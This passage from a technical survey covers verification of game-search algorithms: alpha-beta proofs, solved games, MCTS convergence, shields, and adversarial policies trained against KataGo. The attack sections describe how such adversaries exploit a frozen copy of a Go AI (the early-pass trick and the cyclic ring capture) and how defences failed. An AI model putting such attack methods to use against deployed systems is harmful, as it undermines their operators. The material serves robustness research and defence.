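The proof failed for a similar algorithm from a 1986 review by Tony Marsland. The main difference is that the Wikipedia variant uses a stored bound only if it ends the search immediately, whereas Marsland's variant also uses it to narrow the search window.

Dafny could not prove the case in which a table lookup raises α above the value that the search eventually returns. This led Wesselink and colleagues to a small counterexample. Both variants search a position v to depth 2 with the window (0, 5). The table already contains an entry from a depth-4 search, which says that v is worth at least 3. The player to move at v can choose b or e, and the scores are from that player's point of view:

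| Step | Marsland's variant | Wikipedia variant |
|---|---|---|
| Look up v, "at least 3" | Raises α from 0 to 3 | Ignores the entry, because 3 is below β = 5 |
| Play b; a reply scores 0 | b is worth at most 0 | b is worth at most 0 |
| Play e; the first reply scores 2 | 2 is below α = 3, so it stops here | 2 is inside the window, so it continues |
| The second reply to e scores 1 | Never visited | e is worth 1 |
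| Value returned for v | 2 | 1 |

Only two trees could serve as a witness. The tree cut off at depth 2 has the value 1, and the full tree has the value 4 because deeper play after b turns out well, so neither justifies a result of 2.

The stored bound of at least 3 is correct for the deeper tree, whose value is 4. The error comes from using that bound to prune a shallower tree whose value is 1. This can happen in a real run, since the researchers also give a search that starts from an empty table, creates the entry itself and then returns 2 at the root.

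Wesselink and colleagues don't conclude that Marsland's algorithm plays badly. It may satisfy another useful definition of correctness, but nobody has stated one. They also tested the other differences between the variants separately. Fail-soft search and a rule that protects deeper entries both preserve correctness. Setting the flag by comparing the result with the current α instead of the original α is safe only if the program checks the three cases in a different order.

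### What these proofs leave open

A verified search returns the correct minimax result for the leaf scores it receives. The proof still holds even if a network or a handwritten formula gives a lost position a high score and the search therefore selects the move that leads there.

The proof also relies on a simplified model of a game program. In the model, two positions are the same only if everything that can follow from them is the same, while real programs compare short hash codes that can occasionally match for different positions. The model has no repeated positions within a line of play. The proof covers a Dafny version of the published pseudocode, so a chess engine written in another language could still contain a mistake. Neither Nipkow nor Wesselink and colleagues verify Monte Carlo tree search.

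### Proof trees and proof numbers

Leaf scores are not a problem if every leaf is a finished game, because the rules then determine the score. To prove that a player wins, a solver needs a proof tree, also called a solution tree. It contains one move for each position where that player is to move and every legal move where the opponent is to move, and every leaf is a win for that player.

This is much smaller than the full game tree. With 10 moves in every position and a depth of 6, the full tree has 1,000,000 leaves. If each player moves three times, a proof that White gets at least some value v has only 10³ = 1,000 leaves, because it needs one move at each of White's turns. A proof that White gets at most v also has 1,000 leaves, and the two share one. Alpha-beta can therefore find the exact value with 1,999 leaves, in line with the general formula in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Alpha Beta*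 for b moves and depth n:

b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1.

This is the best case, in which the search always tries the best move first. If it always tries the worst moves first, it saves nothing.

Proof-number search chooses which position to examine next by estimating how much work remains to prove or disprove that a given player wins. A position's proof number is the smallest number of unsolved leaves that would have to turn out to be wins for that player to prove that the position is won. Its disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out not to be wins to disprove it. When that player is to move, one winning move is enough, so the position's proof number is the smallest proof number among its child positions, and its disproof number is the sum of their disproof numbers. When the opponent is to move, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the smallest.

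Suppose the opponent has 12 replies to move A and 2 replies to move B, all unsolved. The proof numbers are 12 for A and 2 for B, so the search tries B first. If one reply refutes B, B's proof number becomes infinite, the proof number of the whole position rises from 2 to 12, and the search turns to A. This works well in games where some lines leave the opponent few choices. A depth-first version, df-pn, keeps the numbers in a transposition table so that the program doesn't have to hold the whole tree in memory.

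### Checkers and Othello

A game is weakly solved when its result under perfect play is known, along with a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. A strong solution gives perfect play from every position that can arise. An ultra-weak solution gives the result without a strategy. For example, a short argument shows that the first player wins Hex but gives no winning strategy.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), proving that perfect play leads to a draw. One program managed the proof tree and sent positions to other programs to solve. According to *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), those programs combined df-pn with Chinook, a checkers program whose developers had claimed superhuman strength about ten years earlier. Chinook's strength helped the search find good moves but did not itself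 prove any result.

Othello is much larger, with an estimated 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports that it is also a draw. The proof has three stages:

1. List all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations once, and estimate their values.
2. Choose 2,587 of them whose estimated values, if correct, would make the starting position a draw.
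3. Prove those values by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of the Othello program Edax.

Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total, about a billion for each problem it solved. In many of these problems, one side seemed clearly ahead, but they still needed a proof because an estimate that a position is winning can be wrong.

The result depends on Edax and the computers that ran it. Takizawa acknowledges that hardware faults are possible but considers the result nearly indisputable, partly because the machines had error-correcting memory. This memory helps against random faults but wouldn't catch a bug in Edax, which could affect many of the 1.5 billion answers in the same way.

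In the forum discussion *Othello is solved (weakly)*, Delorme (2023), who wrote Edax, approved of the changes to the program. He had tested it on thousands of positions and was "pretty sure" that its endgame solver was correct. The blog Computational Complexity (2023) pointed out that nobody had independently verified or refereed the work, and *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (March 2024), an article from Japan's Information Processing Society (IPSJ), said much the same. No other group seems to have repeated the full computation since. At the speed Takizawa reports, that would take about 1,300 years on a single 3 GHz processor core, although a large cluster could do it much faster.

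Takizawa describes the result as "just above" the criteria for a weak solution. The program that never loses looks up its early moves in a table and then must run Edax during the game, which can take a lot of computation in some positions. The program also isn't guaranteed to win if the opponent blunders.

*Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a stronger standard that covers positions reached through one player's mistakes. A semi-strong solution gives the correct value of every position that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly, along with the best moves for that player. It leaves out positions that arise only if both players make mistakes. Takizawa computed such a solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. An attempt to list every reachable position, as a strong solution requires, ran out of storage after listing more than four trillion positions.

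### Go, where the history matters

In Go, the same board can have different values depending on how the players reached it. The positional superko rule forbids a player from recreating any earlier whole-board position, so a capture can be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another. A transposition table that stores "Black wins" for a board can therefore give a false result when the search reaches that board through different moves.

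Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, describe a df-pn solver called Sanko that can reuse a proof when it reaches the same board by another route. Suppose Sanko has proved that Black wins from a board. On the new route, the superko rule may forbid moves that the proof allowed, because they would recreate earlier boards. The proof still holds if this only removes options for White, but it may fail if Black needs one of the forbidden moves. Sanko therefore checks whether any board on the new route could be one that Black creates in the stored proof. It never reuses a proof that relied on the superko rule to forbid one of White's moves, since that move might now be legal.

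With this check, Sanko needed 112 million expansions (the paper's measure of search steps) on a 3 × 7 board, compared with 664 billion when it reused results only after an identical history. It solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes with six threads. The previous best solver for these rules took 5.25 hours with six processes, though it ran on a laptop.

On the 4 × 7 board, the proven result depends heavily on the exact rule against repetition. An earlier solver found that Black wins all 28 points, but it used a simpler rule, under which a pass makes a forbidden recapture legal again. Kharma and Schintke found that Black wins by only 12 under superko. They proved that Black wins if White gets a bonus of 11.5 points and that White wins if the bonus is 12.5. The earlier search was correct under its own rule, just as a verifier can correctly prove a property that its user did not intend.

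When Sanko tries to prove that a player wins, it can also skip some of that player's moves, such as filling in the player's own eyes. This is sound, because a player who wins with fewer options also wins with all of them, but it can miss a win. On the 1 × 12 board with a 1.5-point bonus for White, Black can win only by using such a move, and Sanko found the proof only after it stopped skipping them.

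### Networks that choose where to search

A learned model can speed up a solver without becoming part of the proof. Sanko uses a simple model, with 14 inputs such as the number of stones and liberties, to set the initial proof and disproof numbers of new positions. These numbers are never zero or infinite, so the model can't mark a position as won or lost. Any weights would give the same final values, but the trained weights reduced the number of expansions by a factor of 4.7 compared with treating all new positions alike.

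Wu and colleagues used an AlphaZero-style network to solve openings in Killall-Go on a 7 × 7 board. In this variant, Black starts with two stones and must capture everything, while White wins by keeping a single group alive. Ordinary AlphaZero training is poorly suited to this task. A proof must cover every bad move by the losing side, but the network trains on games between strong players and has rarely trained on the positions that follow such moves. The training also doesn't reward quick wins more than slow ones, although a quick win usually needs a smaller proof.

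The researchers therefore trained a "proof cost network", which estimates the logarithm of the number of positions the solver will have to search. They also kept training it during the proof on positions the search had recently reached. On 16 openings, this reduced the total time from 11.8 days to 2.8 days.

One position shows how a bad estimate can lengthen a search. The original network gave one winning move a probability of 0.416 and another 0.133, so the solver mostly searched the first and needed 1.63 billion nodes to settle the position. After further training, the solver switched to the second move and reached the same conclusion with 136 million nodes.

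This safety depends on the network only ordering the moves and deciding which positions to examine first. If the network could also discard one of the loser's replies that looked weak, a wrong estimate could produce a false proof.

A solver's answers can also differ from those of human experts. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran their solver on seven problems from a book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun, and its answers to two of them differed from the book's. They also report that the solver misestimates the values of some rare patterns, so such differences are worth checking by other means.

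### Proven results inside Monte Carlo tree search

Ordinary MCTS averages the values it finds below each position, so it can be slow to recognise a forced win. Suppose 99 evaluations below a position average −0.2 for the player to move, and a 100th, for a move that wins at once, is 1. The average is then −0.188, although the position is won.

Mark Winands, Yngvi Björnsson and Jahn-Takeshi Saito introduced MCTS-Solver in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver* (2008). It adds proven wins and losses to the tree. A position is a proven win if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent, and a proven loss only if every legal move leads to a proven win for the opponent. The search passes these results up the tree along with the averages. Wu and colleagues use a solver of this kind, so the tree that PUCT explores can become a proof.

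Purgał and Kaliszyk (2021), in *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic*, extend the idea to lower and upper bounds, which they call certain value propagation. They developed it for a game in which one player constructs a theorem and the other has to prove it. A finished game has equal bounds, and an unfinished position starts with bounds of −1 and 1. If the player to move wants a high value, then

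lower(n) = the largest lower bound among the next positions,

upper(n) = the largest upper bound among the next positions.

For the other player, the smallest bounds apply. The search then moves the average v(n) inside the bounds:

v_c(n) = max(lower(n), min(upper(n), v(n))).

In the example, the winning move raises the lower bound to 1, so v_c is 1 instead of −0.188. Positions higher in the tree use the corrected value in their averages.

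The bounds can also prove partial results. If a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1, a lower bound of 0 proves that the player can at least draw. But the search can tighten the bounds only by reaching finished games. If 1,600 simulations from an opening position reach none, the bounds at the root stay at −1 and 1, and the agent's choice depends entirely on the network's estimates.

### Checking a result without trusting the solver

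A complete proof tree is a certificate, and a short program that knows only the rules can check it:

1. At each of the winner's turns, confirm that the tree contains a legal move.
2. At each of the opponent's turns, generate all the legal moves and confirm that the tree answers every one.
3. At each leaf, confirm that the rules give the claimed result.

The checker doesn't need the network, the proof numbers or the solver's table. According to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025), the full solution trees for the 16 Killall-Go openings are public. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024) describes two shortcuts in the solver. One skips moves outside the area that matters, and the other, Benson's algorithm, identifies groups that can never be captured. Besides replaying moves, a checker for these trees has to confirm that each shortcut is valid where the solver used it.

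Such rules can fail when the rules of the game change. Benson's algorithm assumes that a player can always capture stones that invade safe territory, but under superko the capture may be illegal. Kharma and Schintke give another example on a 3 × 3 board where Benson's algorithm awards Black all nine points. If Black has just passed, White can end the game by passing too. The area score is then 3–3, and White wins on the bonus. They had to strengthen the algorithm and prove the new version sound.

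Sanko's results have no certificates that an outside program can check. Kharma and Schintke instead published the solver and the exact commands for every run. Anyone can repeat the computation, but doing so would repeat any bug in the solver. Kharma and Schintke also tested Sanko against a slower solver and found no mismatches in more than 70,000 comparisons of several kinds.

They also estimated the risk of accidental hash matches. To see how much a wrong table entry matters, they inserted 90,883 faults into test runs, and only one changed a result. They put the chance that hashing made any of their published values wrong at no more than 2 in 10^16. By comparison, one manufacturer's design target for silent processor errors implies a risk of about 2 in a million for a 20-hour run. Neither figure includes the risk of a programming mistake.

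Storing the tree may be impractical for large proofs. A solver can leave out part of the proof and let the checker recompute it, as with certificates for networks. Takizawa distinguishes such a certificate from a solution artifact, which contains what a program needs to play perfectly.

Endgame tablebases are easier to check. A program builds one backwards from checkmate, first marking the positions where the player to move can give mate, then those where every move allows this, and so on. In Hurd's *Formally Verified Endgame Tables*, the loop continues until the distances to mate stop changing.

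A separate program can check the finished table by comparing each position with the positions one move later. Results are for the player to move, and distances count both players' moves. For a win in n, some move must lead to a loss in n − 1. For a loss in n, every legal move must lead to a win in at most n − 1. For a draw, no move may lead to a loss for the opponent, and at least one must lead to a draw unless the rules already make the position drawn. Without the distances, a table could list a cycle of positions as wins for one player, each justified only by the next, and pass the check even though nobody ever gives mate.

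These checks still depend on a correct program for generating legal moves. Joe Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005) addressed this by defining the laws of chess in a theorem prover and deriving the tables for all four-piece endgames without pawns from that definition. The correctness of those tables then depends on the theorem prover, the software it used to handle large sets of positions, and the written definition of the rules.

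### The limit that game size sets

Pruning roughly halves the exponent in the size of the search, but the search still grows exponentially. On Go boards with at least two rows, Kharma and Schintke found that the effort grows about tenfold for every two or three extra points. The largest boards they solved have 30 points. For the 5 × 6 board, the two proofs took a total of about 19 hours on a machine with 192 threads. Kharma and Schintke estimate that the 6 × 6 board would need at least 10^14 expansions, or about 50 days.

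A full Go board has 361 points, 325 more than the 6 × 6 board. If the same trend continued, solving it would take between 10^122 and 10^176 expansions. The extrapolation is crude, but no plausible improvement in hardware would close a gap that large. Even Killall-Go on a 7 × 7 board had no complete proof when Wu and colleagues solved their 16 openings, although many experts believe White wins. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) lists chess, shogi and Go among the games still far from solved.

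In a large game, a solver can still prove the outcome of positions near the end, or of local fights that don't depend on the rest of the board. In ordinary middlegame positions, the search has to stop long before the game ends and use estimates at the leaves.

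## Agents that combine a network with Monte Carlo tree search

A proof about the whole agent has to propagate bounds on the network's leaf estimates up the search tree. This is straightforward if the tree has a fixed shape. It is much harder for MCTS, because the estimates also determine which positions the search examines.

### Intervals backed up through a fixed search

Suppose an agent looks two moves ahead. It can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. For every position in a set X, a verifier has bounded the network's value at each of the four leaves, from the agent's point of view:

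| Move | After first reply | After second reply | Backed-up interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| B | −0.3 to 0.0 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |

The opponent picks the reply with the lower value, so the backed-up interval runs from the smaller of the two lower bounds to the smaller of the two upper bounds. A is worth at least 0.1 and B at most 0, which proves that the agent plays A in every position in X.

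The proof fails if every leaf interval is widened by 0.05 or more at both ends. With a widening of 0.1, for example, A would range from 0.0 to 0.5 and B from −0.4 to 0.1. These ranges overlap, so the answer would be "unknown".

The intervals can overlap even if the agent never plays B, because they are computed separately for each leaf, although all four leaves come from the same starting position. A stone that lowers the values after A may also lower those after B. A verifier can account for this by putting four copies of the network into one query and checking whether any position in X makes B's backed-up value at least as high as A's. With AlphaGo Zero's smaller network, that query would contain about 14.4 million ReLUs, slightly more than VGG16. With 30 moves at each of the two levels, the query would need up to 900 copies of the network.

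### From the network's value to the true result

So far the proof covers only the network's value estimates. Extending it to the game requires a bound ε on the difference between the network's value and the true value at each leaf. Taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest error, so the backed-up values are also within ε of the true ones. A's true value is then at least 0.1 − ε and B's is at most ε, so A is the better move if ε is below 0.05.

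In Go, no such small ε can hold for these leaves. With a fractional bonus for White, every position is either a win (1) or a loss (−1) under perfect play, so a network that outputs 0.3 is wrong by at least 0.7. But a much weaker bound, ε < 1, would be enough, because the network's value would then have the right sign at every leaf. Both replies to A would lead to wins and one reply to B would lead to a loss, so A wins and B loses. However, proving that the signs are right requires solving the leaf positions, which is infeasible in an ordinary middlegame.

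Researchers can measure the error directly in solved games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero agents against perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner. The agents played well, but they made decisive mistakes early, at points where they had to preserve a winning property over many moves. High win rates and smooth training curves did not reveal these mistakes. The study covers only two small games, so it does not show how large the errors are in Go.

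### Unrolling MCTS

In a fixed search, the verifier knows the leaves in advance. In MCTS, the leaf that simulation t reaches depends on the network's outputs in all the earlier simulations:

s_t = leaf(s_0, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

y_t = f(s_t)

Here s_0 is the current position and y_t contains the move probabilities and the value for leaf s_t. A search with n simulations is therefore a chain of up to n network evaluations, with discrete choices between them.

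For example, suppose two moves, A and B, each have a prior of 0.5 and one visit, and the constant c in the PUCT formula is 1. Both moves get the same exploration bonus, about 0.35, so the next simulation goes to the one with the higher value. If A's value lies between 0.1 and 0.3 over X and B's between 0.15 and 0.25, either could be higher, so the verifier has to split the query into two cases. The search adds a position below A in one case and below B in the other, and the two cases contain different trees from then on. If every simulation involved one such choice, a search of 1,600 simulations would give up to 2^1,600 cases.

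Within a single case, every visit count is known, so √N(s)/(1+N(s,a)) is a constant, and each Q is an average of earlier values. Every comparison between PUCT scores is therefore a linear inequality in the network's outputs, and a branch-and-bound tool could split on "the search picks A here" much as it splits on "this ReLU is active". The obstacles are the number of cases and the billions of ReLUs in each one.

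A proof can sometimes avoid the unrolling by limiting how often the search can visit a bad move. Suppose that, whatever path the search takes, the bad move's average value never rises above −0.1, another move's average never falls below 0, and the bad move's prior is at most 0.05. After the first visit, the search picks the bad move again only if its bonus makes up the difference:

0.05·√N(s)/(1+N(s,a)) ≥ 0.1.

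During 1,600 simulations, √N(s) never exceeds 40, so the bad move gets at most 20 visits. If there are 30 other legal moves, at least one of them gets more than 50 visits, so the agent does not play the bad move.

The assumption about averages is the weak point because it may fail even when the bad move clearly loses. The search also tries some of the opponent's poor replies to that move, and these raise its average. A useful proof would also need to bound how often the search visits those replies, and do the same at each level further down the tree. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues classifies methods for single decisions and for policies over many steps, but lists none for a policy combined with tree search.

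Developers can check which move the agent plays in a single position without formal verification, by fixing the random board rotations and the order of the threads and running the agent once.

### Convergence, and how slow it can be

Theorems about MCTS usually let the number of simulations grow without limit. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved the best-known one in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). Their algorithm, UCT, picks the move with the largest

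Q(s,a) + C·√(ln N(s)/N(s,a)).

The theorem applies to decision problems with a fixed number of steps, finitely many actions and rewards between 0 and 1. It requires the constant C to grow with the number of steps. After n simulations, the bias of the average value at the root is O(log(n)/n). The probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero at a polynomial rate.

The argument starts at the last decision and works upwards. At that decision, each action returns random rewards with a fixed average, so the search gradually concentrates on the best action and the average reward for the position approaches the best achievable value. One level up, the average reward of each action changes at first but then converges, so a similar argument applies.

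Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) that UCT can take an extremely long time to find the best reward. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses whether to stop or continue. With four decisions, stopping gives a reward of 0.75 at the first, 0.5 at the second, 0.25 at the third and 0 at the fourth, while continuing to the end gives 1. Until the search reaches the end, every reward it finds beyond the first decision is below 0.75, so UCT continues past that decision only about ln n times in n simulations. The same happens at the second decision, so the third gets about ln(ln n) visits. The number of simulations needed to find the reward of 1 grows as a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…)), whose height increases with the depth of the tree.

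Few real positions are this misleading, but a chess sacrifice that looks bad until the final move has something of the same structure.

Devavrat Shah, Qiaomin Xie and Zhi Xu returned to the original theorem in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). They argued that its proof was incomplete, because it assumed that averages settle down faster than they may in fact do. They replaced the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the visit count and proved a bound for problems in which later rewards count for less. For a tree of depth H, the error at the root is at most

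γ^H·ε_0 + O(1/√n),

where ε_0 is the largest error in the leaf values and γ, which is below 1, is the factor by which rewards lose weight at each step. More simulations shrink only the second term. Board games have no such factor (γ = 1), so a leaf error can reach the root at full size, just as it did in the fixed search.

PUCT also uses a power of the visit count, but with a learned network it does not satisfy all the assumptions of these theorems. In UCT, leaf scores come from random play-outs, and the theorem relies on repeated samples averaging out to the right value. A network gives the same value each time it evaluates a position, so averaging repeated evaluations does not reduce its error. Only finished games supply true results. PUCT would eventually search all of a finite game if every prior is positive, but nobody can run it for long enough on a full Go board.

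Tiny priors kept KataGo from finding the right move in a search of 50 simulations, and they can delay a good move for far longer. If the favourite move has an average value of 0.5, c is 1 and the right move has a prior of 0.0001, the search first tries the right move after about 25 million simulations. If the prior is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, the search never tries the move.

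### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

None of these theorems limits how badly a strong Go program can play after a few thousand simulations, and attacks have shown that such programs can play very badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries could win only by making legal moves in a normal game, whereas Lan and colleagues added stones to existing positions.

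An adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its modified tree search selects moves much as AlphaZero does on the adversary's turns and samples them from KataGo's policy network on KataGo's turns. The attacker therefore must be able to run KataGo's network but doesn't need to see its weights. Training starts against weak early versions of KataGo, then moves to stronger versions, and then to versions that search more.

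The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and trained a second adversary. This "cyclic" adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The table shows its results against KataGo's strongest network at the time, without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits (simulations) per move.

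| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million visits is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but search clearly did not remove the weakness.

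The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This helps explain why search offered so little protection. If the network overrates nearly every position that contains the ring, averaging over many leaves can't cancel its errors in the way Silver and colleagues suggested.

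The weakness extends beyond one copy of KataGo. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. A Go expert on the KataGo attack team learned the cyclic strategy from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

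KataGo is strong in ordinary play. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone handicap, and said he was not confident that he could do so consistently. Although the bot that lost with nine extra stones was an earlier version, strength against good players is clearly weak evidence of how a program performs in the worst case.

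### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutions learn a local test for whether a group is safe and that this test fails on large rings.

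| Defence | New adversary | Visits of the defended program | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
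| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence stopped, or nearly stopped, the attacks it had trained on, but failed against a new one. All the attacks except the gift attack were variations on the ring, with differences that a human would barely notice. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the superko rule then forbids the recapture it needs.

The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutions are the cause, but Tseng and colleagues tested only one fairly small transformer, and a deeper one might do better. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter a position it consistently misjudges.

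The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The separately trained adversary in the table was still winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search increased to 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They think training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

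Other researchers have tried networks that combine convolutions with attention. Tseng and colleagues cite one that was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable on a set of cyclic positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests such hybrids against the original cyclic adversary. This is a weak test of a defence because that adversary was trained against a different network, and the results above show how much an attack can improve when trained against its actual target.

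It is also hard to say what a successful defence would have to prove. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards: the program should never lose through a blunder that a human would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute, and extra search should let it overcome its weaknesses. These are sensible goals for testing, but none defines a set of forbidden outputs that a verifier could check.

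### What a thousand wins can prove

A long winning streak, like a million passed tests of a network, supports only a statistical claim. If an agent wins 1,000 test games in a row, we can be 95% confident that its loss rate against opponents from the same source is below about 0.3%.

KataGo with the passing rule won all 1,000 games against the first adversary. Without search, it then lost all 1,048 games against the cyclic adversary. The statistics were correct both times, because the 0.3% limit applied only to the opponent used in the test games. Testing against more varied opponents would have revealed the weakness only if one of them exploited it.

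The same reasoning limits statistical model checking, which estimates an agent's performance from simulated runs. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, use a standard inequality to calculate how many runs are enough. If the total reward always lies between a and b, then

n ≥ (b − a)²/(2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

independent runs give an average within ε of the true expected reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating a win rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 games. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the search, so it works for agents that no verifier can handle. But the agent and its surroundings must behave the same way, in the statistical sense, in every run. That is reasonable for the paper's version of Pac-Man, where the ghosts move at random. It is not reasonable for an opponent who studies the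 agent.

### Shields

Developers can also get a guarantee by building it into the agent. A shield is a program that blocks certain moves, whatever the network and the search prefer. One way to construct a shield starts from the states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which the agent could be forced out:

W_0 = all states that are safe now

W_{k+1} = the states in W_k with at least one action whose every possible result is in W_k

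When the set stops changing, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the state inside it. This final set, W, is an inductive invariant like those used to verify policies over many moves, except that the developers compute it first and force the agent to respect it. The proof needs no bounds on the network and holds for any number of simulations, but it assumes that the model includes everything that can happen and that the shield's code is correct.

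The shield only has to restrict the move at the root, since that is the only one the agent plays. Restricting moves deeper in the tree is still useful, because otherwise the search may value a position highly for a later move that the shield will block.

An endgame tablebase can act as a shield in chess. In a won position, it can limit the search to moves that bring checkmate closer, so the agent would win even if its network had random weights. For a full Go board, building a shield that keeps the agent from ever reaching a lost position would require solving the game.

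Narrower shields are easy to build but guarantee less. The passing rule that Wang and colleagues added to KataGo was in effect a shield against passing too early. It worked perfectly against the first adversary but had no effect on the cyclic one. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete problems.

Shields also exist for environments that nobody can model exactly. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a robot that plans its path through a crowd and constructs a shield as it goes. The robot predicts where pedestrians will walk and uses a statistical method to estimate how far off the predictions may be. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, so it depends on the statistical method as well as the planning.

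### Symbolic advice

Computing a shield in advance normally requires going through every state. Damien Busatto-Gaston, Debraj Chakraborty and Jean-François Raskin avoided this in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020). Symbolic advice is a logical condition, such as "Pac-Man is not eaten in the next H steps", used to prune the search tree. The agent checks it only from its current state. The paper proves that MCTS keeps its usual convergence guarantees under suitable advice.

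The later work by Chakraborty and colleagues uses probabilities. Let η_H(s,a) be the highest probability of staying safe for H steps that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. The advice allows a only if

η_H(s,a) ≥ t·max η_H(s,a′),

where the maximum is over all available actions a′ and t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.50 and t is 0.9, the cut-off is 0.882 and the third move is out.

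Storm, a probabilistic model checker, calculates these probabilities exactly. It can typically handle models with up to about 10^8 states, but the Pac-Man game in the experiments has about 10^16. Which food pellets are left doesn't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so the model can leave out the food, which reduces it to about 10^7 states. Storm needs only the states within H steps of the current one.

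The experiments used H = 8 and t = 1 at the root, which guarantees that every move Pac-Man plays gives the best possible chance of surviving the next eight steps, if the ghosts move at random as in the model. Pac-Man can still die, because that chance may be well below 1 and the guarantee does not cover a trap that closes on the ninth step. With this advice, Pac-Man stayed safe in 90% of games.

Go opponents choose their moves deliberately, so the condition would have to hold for every possible reply, as in a proof search. Looking only a few moves ahead would probably not have protected KataGo from the cyclic attack, because a ring of stones can become impossible to save many moves before it is captured.

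### Replacing the advice with a network

Exact advice is slow. Each call to Storm added eight seconds to a decision that already took nine. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the advice, in a loop that they call sharp DAgger:

1. Train the network on an initial set of states, with safety probabilities from Storm.
2. Play 4,000 games with the moves the network recommends.
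3. Compare the network with Storm on the states that came up, and pick out those where any probability is wrong by more than 0.2.
4. Add these states to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The third step matters because a network can be right in almost every state and still fail in the few that decide a game. After five rounds, a policy that followed the network's advice stayed safe in 58% of games, compared with 70% for one that followed Storm's. With a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen states, the figure was only 18%.

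The trained network runs in three milliseconds, so the agent can use it at every node of the search tree, not just at the root. With t lowered to 0.9 to allow for the network's errors, the agent won 87 of 100 games. Plain MCTS won 55%, and human players in the earlier study won 44% on the same grid.

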